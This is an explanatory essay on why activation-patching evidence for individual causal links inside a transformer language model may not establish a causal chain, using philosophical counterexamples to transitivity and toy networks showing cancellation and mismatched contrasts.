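# When causal links inside a language model do not add up to a causal chain

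## Components, circuits and interventions in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations inside the network produce those scores. Its explanations are often chains, in which a word in the prompt changes one internal component, that component changes another, and the second component changes the answer. Researchers usually test each step by altering one thing inside the network and checking whether the next thing in the chain changes. Evidence for each step may not establish the whole chain, and judging whether it does takes some knowledge of how the network is wired and what the experiments measure.

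### The transformer as a graph

Modern language models are typically transformers. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for each token of the prompt and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Much interpretability work follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In this description, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. At the end, the model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

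Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. A head moves information between positions: it can take something from the stream at the subject of a sentence and add it to the stream at the last word. The heads in one layer work in parallel and independently of one another. An MLP consists of many neurons and applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one layer as

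*H′ = H + Attn(H)*

*H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)*

where *H* holds the residual stream at all positions when it enters the layer and *H″* is the stream when it leaves.

The bare *H* in the upper equation and the bare *H′* in the lower one are the skip connections. The stream continues past the attention heads unaltered, and their output is then added to it; the same happens at the MLP. Whatever an early component added can therefore reach a late one without passing through anything in between. A bypass is any route from an earlier component to the output that does not run through the intermediate component under study. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the architecture guarantees a bypass for every component, and that the other heads in an attention head's layer provide further ones. The shortest route, which Elhage and colleagues call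 the direct path, runs from the embedding along the stream to the output and skips every layer.

This structure makes the transformer a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are components, and arrows run only forward, from each node to every later node whose input it can alter. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, both small open models. If the nodes are single neurons instead, the models they study have between 229,376 and 350,208. There are far more routes than nodes. GPT-2 small, an old model still widely used in this research, has 12 layers with two blocks each, so there are 24 places where a signal can go either through a block or past it. That gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, routes at a single position, even with each layer's heads counted as one block. Most of these routes may contribute almost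 nothing to a given answer, but an explanation that names one route has to show that.

### Features and circuits

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for explanations. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the space of activations that stand for one recognisable property, such as a plural noun. A sparse autoencoder finds them by learning to rebuild an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

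*x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)*

Here the *vᵢ* are the feature directions, *fᵢ(x)* is the strength of each feature on this input (zero for most of them), *b* is a constant, and *ε(x)* is the error in the autoencoder's reconstruction. Their dictionaries held 64 times as many directions as the vector had dimensions, and the error still accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. A transcoder has the same form but a harder task. It predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it replaces a step of computation instead of redescribing a vector. Attribution graphs, which connect active features by weighted arrows for one prompt, commonly use transcoders.

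Autoencoders and transcoders are both stand-ins for the model. In an adversarial test, Ladner and Althoff replaced one content word with a synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same twenty features, GPT-2's autoencoder averaged 0.37 and its transcoder 0.79. Some of that instability comes from the model itself, since its next-token prediction changed on 21 per cent of such swaps. Even so, a claim that two features are linked can be no more certain than the claim that the model uses those features.

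A circuit is a small subgraph of components or features that researchers consider responsible for a task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also requires that the circuit suffice to reproduce the behaviour "under specified interventions", so whether a subgraph counts as a circuit may depend on which interventions are used.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a causal chain with unusually few components in the model pythia-1b. The task is to continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. One attention head in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number to the last position, where eight more neurons influence the choice of verb.

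Yao and colleagues found that the model prefers the right verb by an average log-probability margin of 3.48. When they replaced the circuit's activations with average values, the margin fell to 0.76, a loss of 78 per cent. When they instead inserted the activations from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number, the margin fell to −2.29. A complete reversal would have taken it to −3.48, so the swap produced 83 per cent of the full change. These are large effects for a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, but Yao and colleagues decline to call it complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal.

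Li and Subramani give more general reasons for caution. They extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then removed them. With one discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did; with another method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one example. A circuit can therefore be very important to an answer without explaining much about how the model reached it.

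### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Most of these claims are based on activation patching, an experiment in which researchers replace a component's activation with the value it takes on another prompt and measure the change in output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The manager" and "The managers", which differ only in grammatical number. The right next word is "is" for the first and "are" for the second. A convenient output measure is the logit difference, the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".

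1. Run the model on "The manager" and record the logit difference, which should be positive. This is the original run.
2. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activations of the components of interest. This is the changed run, and its logit difference should be negative.
3. Run "The manager" again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the saved one, and let everything downstream recompute.
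4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from the original run.

Suppose the original run gives +3, the changed run −3 and the patched run +1. The patch has moved the output from +3 to +1, or 2 out of a possible 6, so the researcher credits the component with a third of the effect and goes on to the next one.

During the patched run, every bypass still carries the original value, and this pair of prompts has a very short bypass. "Manager" is both the subject and the last word, so its number is already in the residual stream from which the model predicts the verb, and no attention head has to move it there. The results for pythia-1b are consistent with this. Replacing the circuit with averages removed 67 per cent of the margin on sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 78 per cent on sentences with a phrase between them. Yao and colleagues suggest that the different sentence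 structure is the likely reason.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures. A component that promotes all verbs equally does not change it, and contributions to the residual stream add up roughly in the logit difference but not in probabilities. However, a patch that merely damages the model will tend to push the two logits together, so the fall from +3 to +1 might mean that the component carries grammatical number or that the patch broke something. Checking each logit separately helps to distinguish these explanations.

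The four steps describe noising, which puts a changed value into the original run to test whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts an original value into the changed run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The researcher runs the model on "The managers", replaces one component's activation with its activation from "The manager", and checks whether the preference for "is" comes back.

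Noising and denoising the same component can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy network of three components. Let C be active only if A and B both are. Noising A then switches C off, but denoising A leaves C off, because B still has its changed value. Now let C be active if either A or B is. Noising A leaves C on, because B is still active, but denoising A is enough to switch C back on. Finding no effect with only one of the two methods is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

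How much this matters depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who describe noising as the current default, ranked attention heads by both methods. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, but as low as 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on a task about who gave what to whom, where the prompts differed more.

### Links, contrasts and end-to-end effects

A patching result is evidence of counterfactual dependence. C depends on A if, in the given situation, setting A to some other value would change C. Mueller traces the idea to Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, who developed it into a theory of causation in 1973. Mueller argues that interpretability research has mostly taken this theory for granted.

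A link is a single causal claim between two components, such as "A affects B". The measured outcome can be a component inside the model rather than the model's answer. For example, to test whether an attention head depends on a neuron, researchers patch the neuron and measure the head. The two links in a chain from A through B to the answer therefore come from different experiments. Researchers leave B free and measure it when testing whether A affects B, but they set B directly when testing whether B affects the answer.

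Every such experiment also involves a contrast between a component's actual value and the alternative value the intervention gives it. Comparing "The manager" with "The managers" contrasts singular with plural. This finds components that treat the two differently but misses components that detect a noun of either number, however much the answer relies on them. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Substituting activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while substituting activations from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that handle the language.

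The choice of contrast also changes the size of effects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted factual prompts in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's embedding and by swapping the subject for a similar one. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring MLP activations was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap. "A affects B" is therefore shorthand for saying that changing A from one specific value to another changes B on a specific prompt.

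The end-to-end effect is the change in the output when an experimenter changes the first item of a chain and lets everything downstream respond. If the first item is a word in the prompt, measuring this effect requires no access to the network's interior. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured it in GPT-2 and called it the total effect. They switched the subject between singular and plural and computed the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right verb's. In simple sentences the ratio rose by a factor of between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of the model, while models with random weights showed almost no effect. They then kept the original prompt and set individual neurons to the values that the switch would have given them, an intervention also known as noising.

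In that last experiment, the neuron's new value comes from the changed prompt as a whole. This is more of a problem if the chain starts at a component inside the model than if it starts at the prompt. Let A be one of the subject neurons in pythia-1b and B the layer-13 head. Patching A shows how far A alone moves the head. Patching the head with its value from the changed prompt moves it by as much as all the upstream neurons would together, which may be much further or in another direction. A's change can also reach the output by a route that avoids the head. Researchers therefore need to measure A's end-to-end effect separately. They also need to measure the share of it that travels through B, which they can do with path patching, a method that sends a changed value along chosen routes only. If they have made neither measurement, and know only that A affects B and that B affects the answer,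 can they conclude that A affects the answer, and that it does so through B?

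## Why counterfactual dependence does not pass along a chain

A can affect B, and B can affect the answer, even though changing A makes no difference to the answer. Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, using examples about assassins and boulders, and have worked out fairly precisely where the inference from the two links to the whole chain goes wrong.

A relation is transitive if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A also bears it to C. *Causes of causes* (Broadbent 2010) gives "taller than" as a transitive relation and "touching" as one that is not. Two things that touch the same table need not touch each other, though they may. If causation is not transitive, it resembles touching in that the inference fails only sometimes. When a snooker player strikes the white ball, and the white hits the red and sends it into the pocket, the player has plainly caused the red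 to go in. Most chains are like this, but tests of the separate links can give the same results in chains where the inference fails.

### Causation as a chain of dependences

Lewis (1973) began *Causation* with counterfactual dependence between actual events. An event e depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c. This is true when e is also missing from the possible worlds without c that otherwise most resemble ours.

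Conditionals that work like this are not transitive. Suppose that if the office burned down tonight, the staff would work from home tomorrow, and that if the staff worked from home tomorrow, the cleaners would have an easy day at the office. It does not follow that if the office burned down, the cleaners would have an easy day there. The second conditional is about the least drastic way for the staff to end up working from home, in which the building is still standing.

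Lewis nevertheless wanted causation to be transitive, because of cases where a cause prevents a backup from acting. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) describes a standard one. A trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot caused the death, yet the victim would have died without it. Transitivity gives the right verdict by way of something in between, such as the bullet in flight. The bullet would not have been there without the trainee's shot, and if it had vanished in mid-air, the victim would have lived, because the supervisor had already held her fire.

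Lewis therefore defined a causal chain as a finite sequence of events in which each depends on the one before, and a cause as anything from which such a chain leads to the effect. This makes causation transitive by definition, because two chains joined end to end form a longer chain. Dependence is still not transitive, and Lewis never claimed it was. A researcher might patch A and see B change, then patch B and see the answer change, and report that A causes the answer. The researcher is in effect using Lewis's definition, and the report is correct in that sense of "cause". But the two results do not show whether changing A would change the answer, which is probably what most readers take the report to mean.

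### The boulder and the dog bite

Hitchcock writes the best-known counterexamples as structural equations, in which the value on the left depends on the values on the right but not vice versa. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, he replaces its equation with the new value and recomputes, keeping the other equations unchanged. Activation patching does the same to a component of a network.

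The boulder case comes from an early draft by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and it passes just over his head. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are

*Fall = 1*

*Duck = Fall*

*Survive = max(1 − Fall, Duck)*

All three variables have the value 1. Setting *Duck* to 0 while the boulder still falls gives *Survive* = max(0, 0) = 0, so the hiker's survival depends on his ducking. His ducking depends on the boulder. But setting *Fall* to 0 gives *Survive* = max(1, 0) = 1. He would have been safe without the boulder, so it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him to survive.

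Michael McDermott, also a philosopher, devised the dog-bite example. A right-handed terrorist has to push a button at noon to set off a bomb. Shortly before noon a dog bites his right hand, so he pushes the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. *Push* must now have three values: 0 for no push, 1 for a push with the right hand and 2 for a push with the left.

*Bite = 1*

*Push = 1 + Bite*

*Explode = min(Push, 1)*

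Here *Push* is 2 and *Explode* is 1. Without the bite, *Push* would have been 1 and the bomb would still have exploded, but it would not have exploded without any push. So the push depends on the bite and the explosion depends on the push, but the explosion does not depend on the bite.

Hitchcock distinguishes these two cases, which Lewis treats as the same kind of case in *Causation As Influence*. The boulder affects the hiker's survival in two ways, as a danger and as a warning, and the two effects cancel. The bite has only one route to the explosion, through the push. *Push* changes with *Bite* and *Explode* changes with *Push*, but combining the two functions gives a constant, which Hitchcock calls a failure of composition.

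### Cancellation

The problem in the boulder example also arises in a network of four units. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

*B = A*

*D = A*

*C = ReLU(1 + B − D)*

| Intervention | A | B | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B depends on A, and C depends on B, but C does not depend on A because A also affects C through another unit, D, which bypasses B. Removing A lowers C by 1 through B and raises it by 1 through D, so C does not change. When the experimenter sets only B to 0, D stays at 1, so nothing offsets the drop in C.

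Lewis points out a valid form of the inference, in which "if P, it would be that Q" and "if both P and Q, it would be that R" together entail "if P, it would be that R". In the network, the second premise would be "if A and B were both 0, C would be 0", which is false, as the bottom row of the table shows. Checking such a premise saves no work. Changing A already changes B, so a run in which both have their new values is the same run that measures A's end-to-end effect.

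Exact cancellation is presumably rare in a trained model, but partial cancellation can also mislead. If D = 0.8A, C is 1.2 in the original run. Setting B to 0 lowers C by 1.0, to 0.2, but setting A to 0 lowers it only to 1, so A's end-to-end effect is 0.2. If D = 1.2A, C starts at 0.8, falls to 0 when B is set to 0, and rises to 1 when A is set to 0. Together, the two links suggest that A supports C, but A suppresses it overall. A transformer's architecture allows this because skip connections give every component a bypass.

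### Mismatched contrasts

The dog bite has a counterpart with only three units:

*B = 0.7 + 0.3A*

*C = 1 if B exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise*

With A at 1, B is 1.0 and C is on. Setting A to 0 lowers B to 0.7, so B depends on A. Setting B to 0 turns C off, so C depends on B. But 0.7 is still above the threshold, so setting A to 0 leaves C on, even though A can reach C only through B. The chain fails because the two experiments changed B by different amounts. The first lowered it to 0.7, while the second set it to 0. If the second experiment had also used 0.7, C would have stayed on, and the researcher would have had no reason to infer a chain.

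Lewis describes this failure in terms of influence, his later replacement for simple dependence. One event influences another if a range of small alterations to the first would lead to corresponding alterations in the second. Influence can fail to pass along a chain when every alteration to the first event leaves the second within a range that has the same effect on the third. In the example, any value of A between 0 and 1 puts B between 0.7 and 1.0, and C is on throughout that range.

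He attributed the trouble to that mismatch rather than to the logic of conditionals. This seems wrong for the cancelling network if B is the only middle term, because A and the experimenter make the same change to B, from 1 to 0. But his diagnosis fits if B and D count as one component. A then moves the pair from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which doesn't change C, while the experimenter moves it to (0, 1), which does. Whether a failure counts as cancellation or mismatch can therefore depend on what the researcher treats as one component.

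The same is true of the dog bite. Broadbent classes it as a case of double prevention, in which one event prevents another from preventing something. The bite stops the terrorist from using his right hand, which threatens to prevent the explosion, but it also leads him to use his left, which removes that threat. This reading needs a separate variable for each hand, which creates two routes, as with the boulder. Hitchcock rejects this model for the original story because pushing with the left hand at noon and pushing with the right hand at noon are alternative versions of one event. The two-route model would be appropriate if the terrorist first tried his right hand and used his left a moment later.

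Whether a mismatch occurs also depends on which alternatives are considered. Hitchcock observes that if the dog might have mauled the terrorist so badly that he could not push the button at all, the explosion does depend on what the dog did. In the threshold example, setting A to −1 would lower B to 0.4 and turn C off. If A is the output of a ReLU, it can never be negative, so this possibility is as irrelevant as the mauling. If A does go negative on other prompts, then "C does not depend on A" is true only when comparing A = 1 with A = 0.

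### What it costs to keep transitivity

Lewis knew of these counterexamples and accepted their supposedly absurd conclusions. He recast them as contests between two sides, Black and Red, in which Black makes a move against Red, Red counters it, and Red wins. In one case, Black leaves a bomb outside Red's door, and Red finds it, puts out the fuse, and survives. The bomb caused Red to put out the fuse, and putting it out caused Red to survive, so Lewis concludes that the bomb caused Red's survival.

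He admits to some ambivalence about this and traces it to three mistakes. First, Black's move often delays Red's victory, and people wrongly assume that whatever delays or prevents one version of an event cannot cause another version. Second, planting bombs does not generally help the intended victim, and people confuse what generally happens with what happened on this occasion. Third, people reason that the move was not a cause because Red would have won anyway. But the trainee's shot also made no difference to whether the victim died, and everyone calls it a cause.

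Another argument for transitivity is practical. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, note that people commonly defend "c causes e" by saying that c caused d, which caused e. If this inference were unreliable, people would have to check whether each link was of the kind that passes causation on, and it is not clear that they could always tell. Lewis similarly argues that historians trace chains because they cannot know what would have happened centuries later if some early event had gone differently.

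This argument is much weaker for language models because a researcher can rerun a model with A changed and see the answer, whereas nobody can rerun the fourteenth century. Rerunning the model usually takes no more work than testing one of the links. Keeping transitivity by definition would also allow "A causes the answer" to be true when removing A leaves the answer unchanged, and such a claim is of little use to someone who wants to change what the model does.

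Hitchcock adds an objection from psychology. Everyone sees at once that the trainee caused the death in the assassin case, even though the intermediate event is obscure and the reasoning requires a bullet to disappear in flight. Hardly anyone sees the supposed causation in the boulder case, where the intermediate event is obvious. If people tracked chains of dependence, the causation would be easier to see in the boulder case.

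Hall (2000), in *Causation and the Price of Transitivity*, defended transitivity without counting the boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival. Collins and colleagues describe his strategy as "divide and conquer". Ducking helps the hiker only by preventing a collision that would have prevented his survival, so it is a case of double prevention. If dependence of that sort is not enough for causation, there is no causal chain from the boulder to survival, and the case does not threaten transitivity. But then ducking does not count as a cause of survival either, at least in the transitive sense of "cause", which Hall calls "production" in *Two Concepts of Causation*. Collins and colleagues call the reasons for accepting this consequence "far from decisive", and they report that Hall himself no longer treats transitivity as beyond question.

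Switching cases remain a problem even if we set double prevention aside. Suppose someone throws a switch that diverts a train onto another track, the tracks rejoin, and the train reaches the station just as it would have otherwise. Most people deny that throwing the switch caused the arrival, although a continuous chain of events connects the two. Björnsson, in *How effects depend on their causes*, discusses Hall's attempt to explain this judgement away. Hall changes the story so that, if nobody had thrown the switch, workers would have taken the train apart, shipped the pieces and rebuilt it near the station in time for an identical arrival. People are then much less inclined to deny that throwing the switch was a cause. Hall suggests that in the original story we treat the two similar journeys as a single event, so the switch seems to affect only how the train travelled.

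Björnsson reverses the example. In his version, the train goes through the dismantling, and it would have had an ordinary journey if nobody had thrown the switch. The two journeys differ as much as in Hall's story, but Björnsson expects most people to deny again that the switch caused the arrival. He thinks Hall's version works by making it easy to forget that the train would have arrived anyway. He gives no survey evidence, so the verdict relies on readers sharing his reaction. If they do, people's judgements in switching cases follow the end-to-end dependence after all.

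### Contrasts and aspects of events

Other replies keep the link claims but make them more specific. Cei Maslen treats causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and a contrast, which is whatever would have happened in place of the cause. Jonathan Schaffer adds a second contrast, for the effect. On his account, a link has the form "c rather than c* caused e rather than e*", and two links form a chain only if the middle event has the same contrast in both.

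This resolves the threshold example. Setting A to 1 rather than 0 causes B to be 1.0 rather than 0.7, and setting B to 1.0 rather than 0 causes C to be on rather than off. The first claim compares B at 1.0 with B at 0.7, while the second compares it with B at 0, so the two claims do not form a chain. The same reasoning resolves the dog bite example. The bite caused a left-handed push rather than a right-handed one, while the bomb exploded because there was a push rather than none.

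L. A. Paul gets a similar result by treating causes and effects as aspects of events, meaning particular properties of those events. In her example, as Collins and colleagues retell it, Suzy breaks her right wrist, so she writes a philosophy paper with her left hand, and a journal accepts it. The break caused the writing to be left-handed, but other aspects of the writing caused the journal to accept the paper.

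Another example from Collins and colleagues shows why it is not enough to deny that causation is transitive. Billy adds a chemical to a firework that makes it explode red instead of yellow, and Suzy later lights it. The red light triggers a detector, and the bang makes a boy cover his ears. Billy's chemical helped trigger the detector by way of the explosion. The explosion also caused the boy to cover his ears, but the chemical did not. Someone who says only that causation is not transitive still has to explain why Suzy's action caused the boy to cover his ears and Billy's did not. Paul's account explains the difference by noting that the chemical affected the explosion's colour, while the boy reacted to its noise.

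Something like this may well be common inside language models. An attention head's output is a vector, and A may change it along one direction while C responds only to another. Patching A would then change the head's output a lot, and patching the whole head would change C a lot, even though the change A makes to the head has no effect on C. This mismatch does not require a threshold. Features are natural candidates for the aspects, if a researcher has found the right ones.

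Naming an aspect is not enough, because the researcher must also say what replaces it. Suppose the middle item in the threshold example is "B is exactly 1.0". Removing A makes this false, since B drops to 0.7. If the second experiment makes it false by setting B to 0, C turns off, and we get the same faulty chain, described more precisely. Lewis doubts that the two proposals differ much and suggests treating both as limits on which alterations of an event are relevant.

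Neither proposal helps with the boulder case. In the cancelling network, A being 1 rather than 0 causes B to be 1 rather than 0, and B being 1 rather than 0 causes C to be 1 rather than 0. The contrasts match, yet A being 1 rather than 0 does not cause C to be 1 rather than 0. Collins and colleagues credit Hall with observing that aspects leave such "hard cases" unresolved. Hitchcock makes this point as part of his reply to Paul. He allows that careful wording might remove the failures of composition, but other counterexamples would survive, so he considers the wish to save transitivity a poor reason for adopting such wording.

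### Active routes

Hitchcock drops transitivity and asks instead whether the cause makes a difference along some route. A route is active if the effect still depends on the cause when we hold every intermediate variable off the route at its actual value. One event causes another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model.

This handles the assassin case without appealing to a bullet in mid-air. The supervisor is not on the direct route from the trainee to the victim, and she did not in fact shoot. If we hold that fixed and remove the trainee's shot, the victim lives, so the route is active and the shot is a cause. This removes much of the original motive for transitivity. The dog bite has only one route to the explosion, so there is nothing to hold fixed, and the explosion still happens without the bite. That route is therefore inactive, as is the only route in the threshold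 example.

The definition does not cover every kind of redundancy. If two causes both occurred and either alone would have been enough, removing one while holding the other fixed changes nothing, so neither has an active route. For such cases, Hitchcock offers a weaker definition that also allows off-route variables to take values they did not actually have, provided that this does not change the rest of the route.

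In the boulder example, the direct route from *Fall* to *Survive* is inactive, because with the hiker's ducking held fixed, he survives with or without a boulder. Testing the route through *Duck* would require holding the danger fixed, but the direct route contains no variable for it. We can only set *Fall* to 0, and the hiker still survives, so this route is inactive too. The boulder therefore did not cause his survival, which agrees with common sense. Hitchcock concedes that this verdict relies on a loophole in the definition.

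He then closes the loophole by inserting a variable. Let *Near* be 1 if the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck:

*Near = Fall*

*Duck = Fall*

*Survive = max(1 − Near, Duck)*

If *Near* is held at 1 and *Fall* is set to 0, the hiker sees nothing and does not duck, but the boulder is still there and kills him. The route through *Duck* is now active, so in this model the boulder's fall counts as a cause of his survival. Hitchcock rejects the model because it requires a boulder to appear in front of the hiker's head without having fallen, which he considers too far-fetched to include. If there were a hidden boulder launcher on the hillside, he would take the possibility seriously and accept that the fall saved the hiker's life.

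The cancelling network already contains the extra variable, because D corresponds to *Near*. If we hold D at 1 and set A to 0, B and C both fall to 0, so the route through B is active. If we instead hold B at 1 and set A to 0, C rises to 2, so the route through D is also active. A is therefore a cause of C by Hitchcock's definition, even though removing A leaves C unchanged. If we delete D and write C = ReLU(1 + B − A), the network computes the same result as before for every value of A and B. But the direct route no longer has a variable to hold fixed, so the route through B becomes inactive.

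Hitchcock's reason for excluding the extra variable does not carry over easily to a neural network, where one line of code can hold D at 1 while A is 0, and nobody has to imagine a miracle. That combination may still never occur on any real prompt. If so, the active route shows how the parts of the network could interact, but not what would happen if the input were different. Hitchcock notes that people sometimes judge causation by a single route and sometimes by the net effect of all routes. In the cancelling network, A's effect through B is 1 and its net effect is 0, so the statement "A affects C through B" is true if it means that the effect through B is nonzero, but false if it means that the net effect is nonzero.

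## Causation as production, and whether a network contains it

Lewis and Hitchcock explain causation by what would have happened if something had been different. On another view, a cause brings about its effect through a continuous local process, whether or not the effect would have happened anyway. Hall calls this production. If a language model contained something like it, a researcher could follow the process from the prompt to the answer, and it might not matter that dependence fails to pass along chains.

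### Five theses and two relations

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall discusses five theses:

- *Transitivity*: whatever causes one of an event's causes is itself a cause of that event.
- *Locality*: a sequence of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects every cause to its effect.
- *Intrinsicness*: take an event together with all its causes back to some earlier time. In any exact duplicate of that structure under the same laws, the duplicates of the causes are causes of the duplicate event.
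- *Dependence*: if one event counterfactually depends on another, wholly distinct event, then the second is a cause of the first.
- *Omissions*: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause or an effect.

Hall argues that anyone who analyzes causation in terms of dependence will need the first three to handle cases like this one. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Pointing to the bullet in mid-air solved the assassin case, but pointing to Suzy's rock in mid-air doesn't work here. If her rock had vanished halfway, the bottle would still have broken, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of the rock's flight. We can still identify Suzy's throw as a cause by locality, since an unbroken path connects it to the bottle, or by intrinsicness, since the same throw would clearly be a cause if Billy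 were absent.

The trouble comes from double prevention. Suzy now flies a bomber, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down a pilot called Enemy, who would otherwise have shot Suzy down. Suzy notices nothing and bombs her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, so by Dependence the shot is a cause of it. Hall shows that this verdict conflicts with each of the first three theses.

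Nothing travels from Billy's fight to Suzy's plane, which violates Locality. Someone might fill the gap with omissions, such as Enemy's failure to approach Suzy and his failure to fire. Hall replies that these omissions, if they have a location, are where Enemy would have met Suzy. That place need not be on the path she actually flew, because she might have swerved to avoid him.

To test Intrinsicness, Hall adds that Enemy was waiting for orders by radio, and that his base would have told him to attack the nearest target. If the base would instead have called him home, Billy's shot and Suzy's flight could be exactly as before, yet the bombing would no longer depend on the shot. To keep Intrinsicness, we would have to count the base's unsent orders, or the intentions behind them, among the causes of the bombing, which Hall considers ridiculous.

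Enemy's alarm clock is a counterexample to transitivity, with the same structure as the boulder case. If the alarm had not rung, Enemy would have missed his patrol and Billy would not have shot him down. If Billy had not shot him down, there would have been no bombing. By transitivity, the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing, although all it did was create a threat, Enemy's aircraft, that Billy then removed.

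Hall concludes that all five theses are true, but of two different relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, while Dependence and Omissions are true of counterfactual dependence. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, even though the shattering would have happened without it. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, but the shot did not produce it.

Hall also offers a definition of production, which he calls speculative. A set of events at one time is minimally sufficient for a later event if, under the laws, those events alone would lead to it and no smaller selection of them would. The members of such sets are producers of the later event if each moment before it has exactly one such set, and tracing back stage by stage gives the same sets as tracing back in one step. For situations that don't meet these conditions, Hall looks for a matching structure in one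 that does, then joins the resulting links into chains. Production is therefore transitive by definition, as causation was for Lewis, though its links are different.

### Objections to the division

Hall concedes ("Dead right") that his arguments do not settle whether the theses fall into these two groups, but he keeps the grouping as a working hypothesis.

Strevens (2013) opposes the division in *Causality Reunified*. In a lecture, *Causal Reality*, he proposes a single causal "stuff" and two levels of discourse about it. That may suit neural networks well, since a trained model performs one computation and researchers can ask different questions about it. Hall would probably not object much, because he is willing to speak of two kinds of causation instead of two concepts, as long as each kind gets its own analysis.

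Cases that combine backup with double prevention are harder. Suppose that a second escort would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still did not produce it, yet many people would give Billy some of the credit. Taylor (2005), in *Unified and Dis-unified Analyses of Causation*, considers such cases a serious failure of Hall's theory and prefers a modified version of Schaffer's unified account. Hall admits that the problem is unsolved, but tentatively suggests holding fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire, which is much like Hitchcock's test for an active route.

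Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, try to define causation using dependence alone. They let an effect depend on its cause under a contingency, meaning some departure from the actual situation, and allow roughly those contingencies that leave the active causal processes undisturbed. If fire A burns down a house just before fire B arrives, the damage depends on fire A under the contingency that nobody started fire B. Their definition therefore counts fire A as the cause, which is the result that production was meant to supply, but it does not always make causation transitive.

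It is also not obvious that production is always transitive. If we treat the push as one event, the dog bite case contains no double prevention. The bite led by a continuous process to a left-handed push, which led by a continuous process to the explosion, so if production is transitive, the bite helped to produce the explosion. Hall regards the remaining counterexamples of this sort as only apparent, but defending that view requires a lot of explaining away, as in the case of the train that takes another track to the same station.

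Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories and finds that none provides a complete reductive analysis, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts of cause. Production may be one such useful concept for language models, even if Hall's division between production and dependence is not final. But it applies only if something in the model connects a cause to its effect, as a rock's flight connects the throw to the impact.

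### What a transformer could conserve

Some philosophers look for production in physics. Wesley Salmon first defined a causal process as one that can transmit a mark, meaning that a change made at one point shows up further along. He wanted to exclude pseudo-processes, such as the moving shadows described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes*. *Causality and Conserved Quantities* (Dowe 1995) recounts how Salmon later replaced marks with the transmission of an invariant quantity.

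In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe states the theory in two propositions. A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity. A causal interaction is a crossing of such paths in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity. For example, a thrown rock carries momentum to a window and exchanges some of it with the glass on impact.

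Marks would be easy to test for in a language model because activation patching already makes them. The researcher alters a component and looks for the alteration downstream. But this would only show that downstream activity depends on the component. Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that the mark theory reduces to a counterfactual theory anyway.

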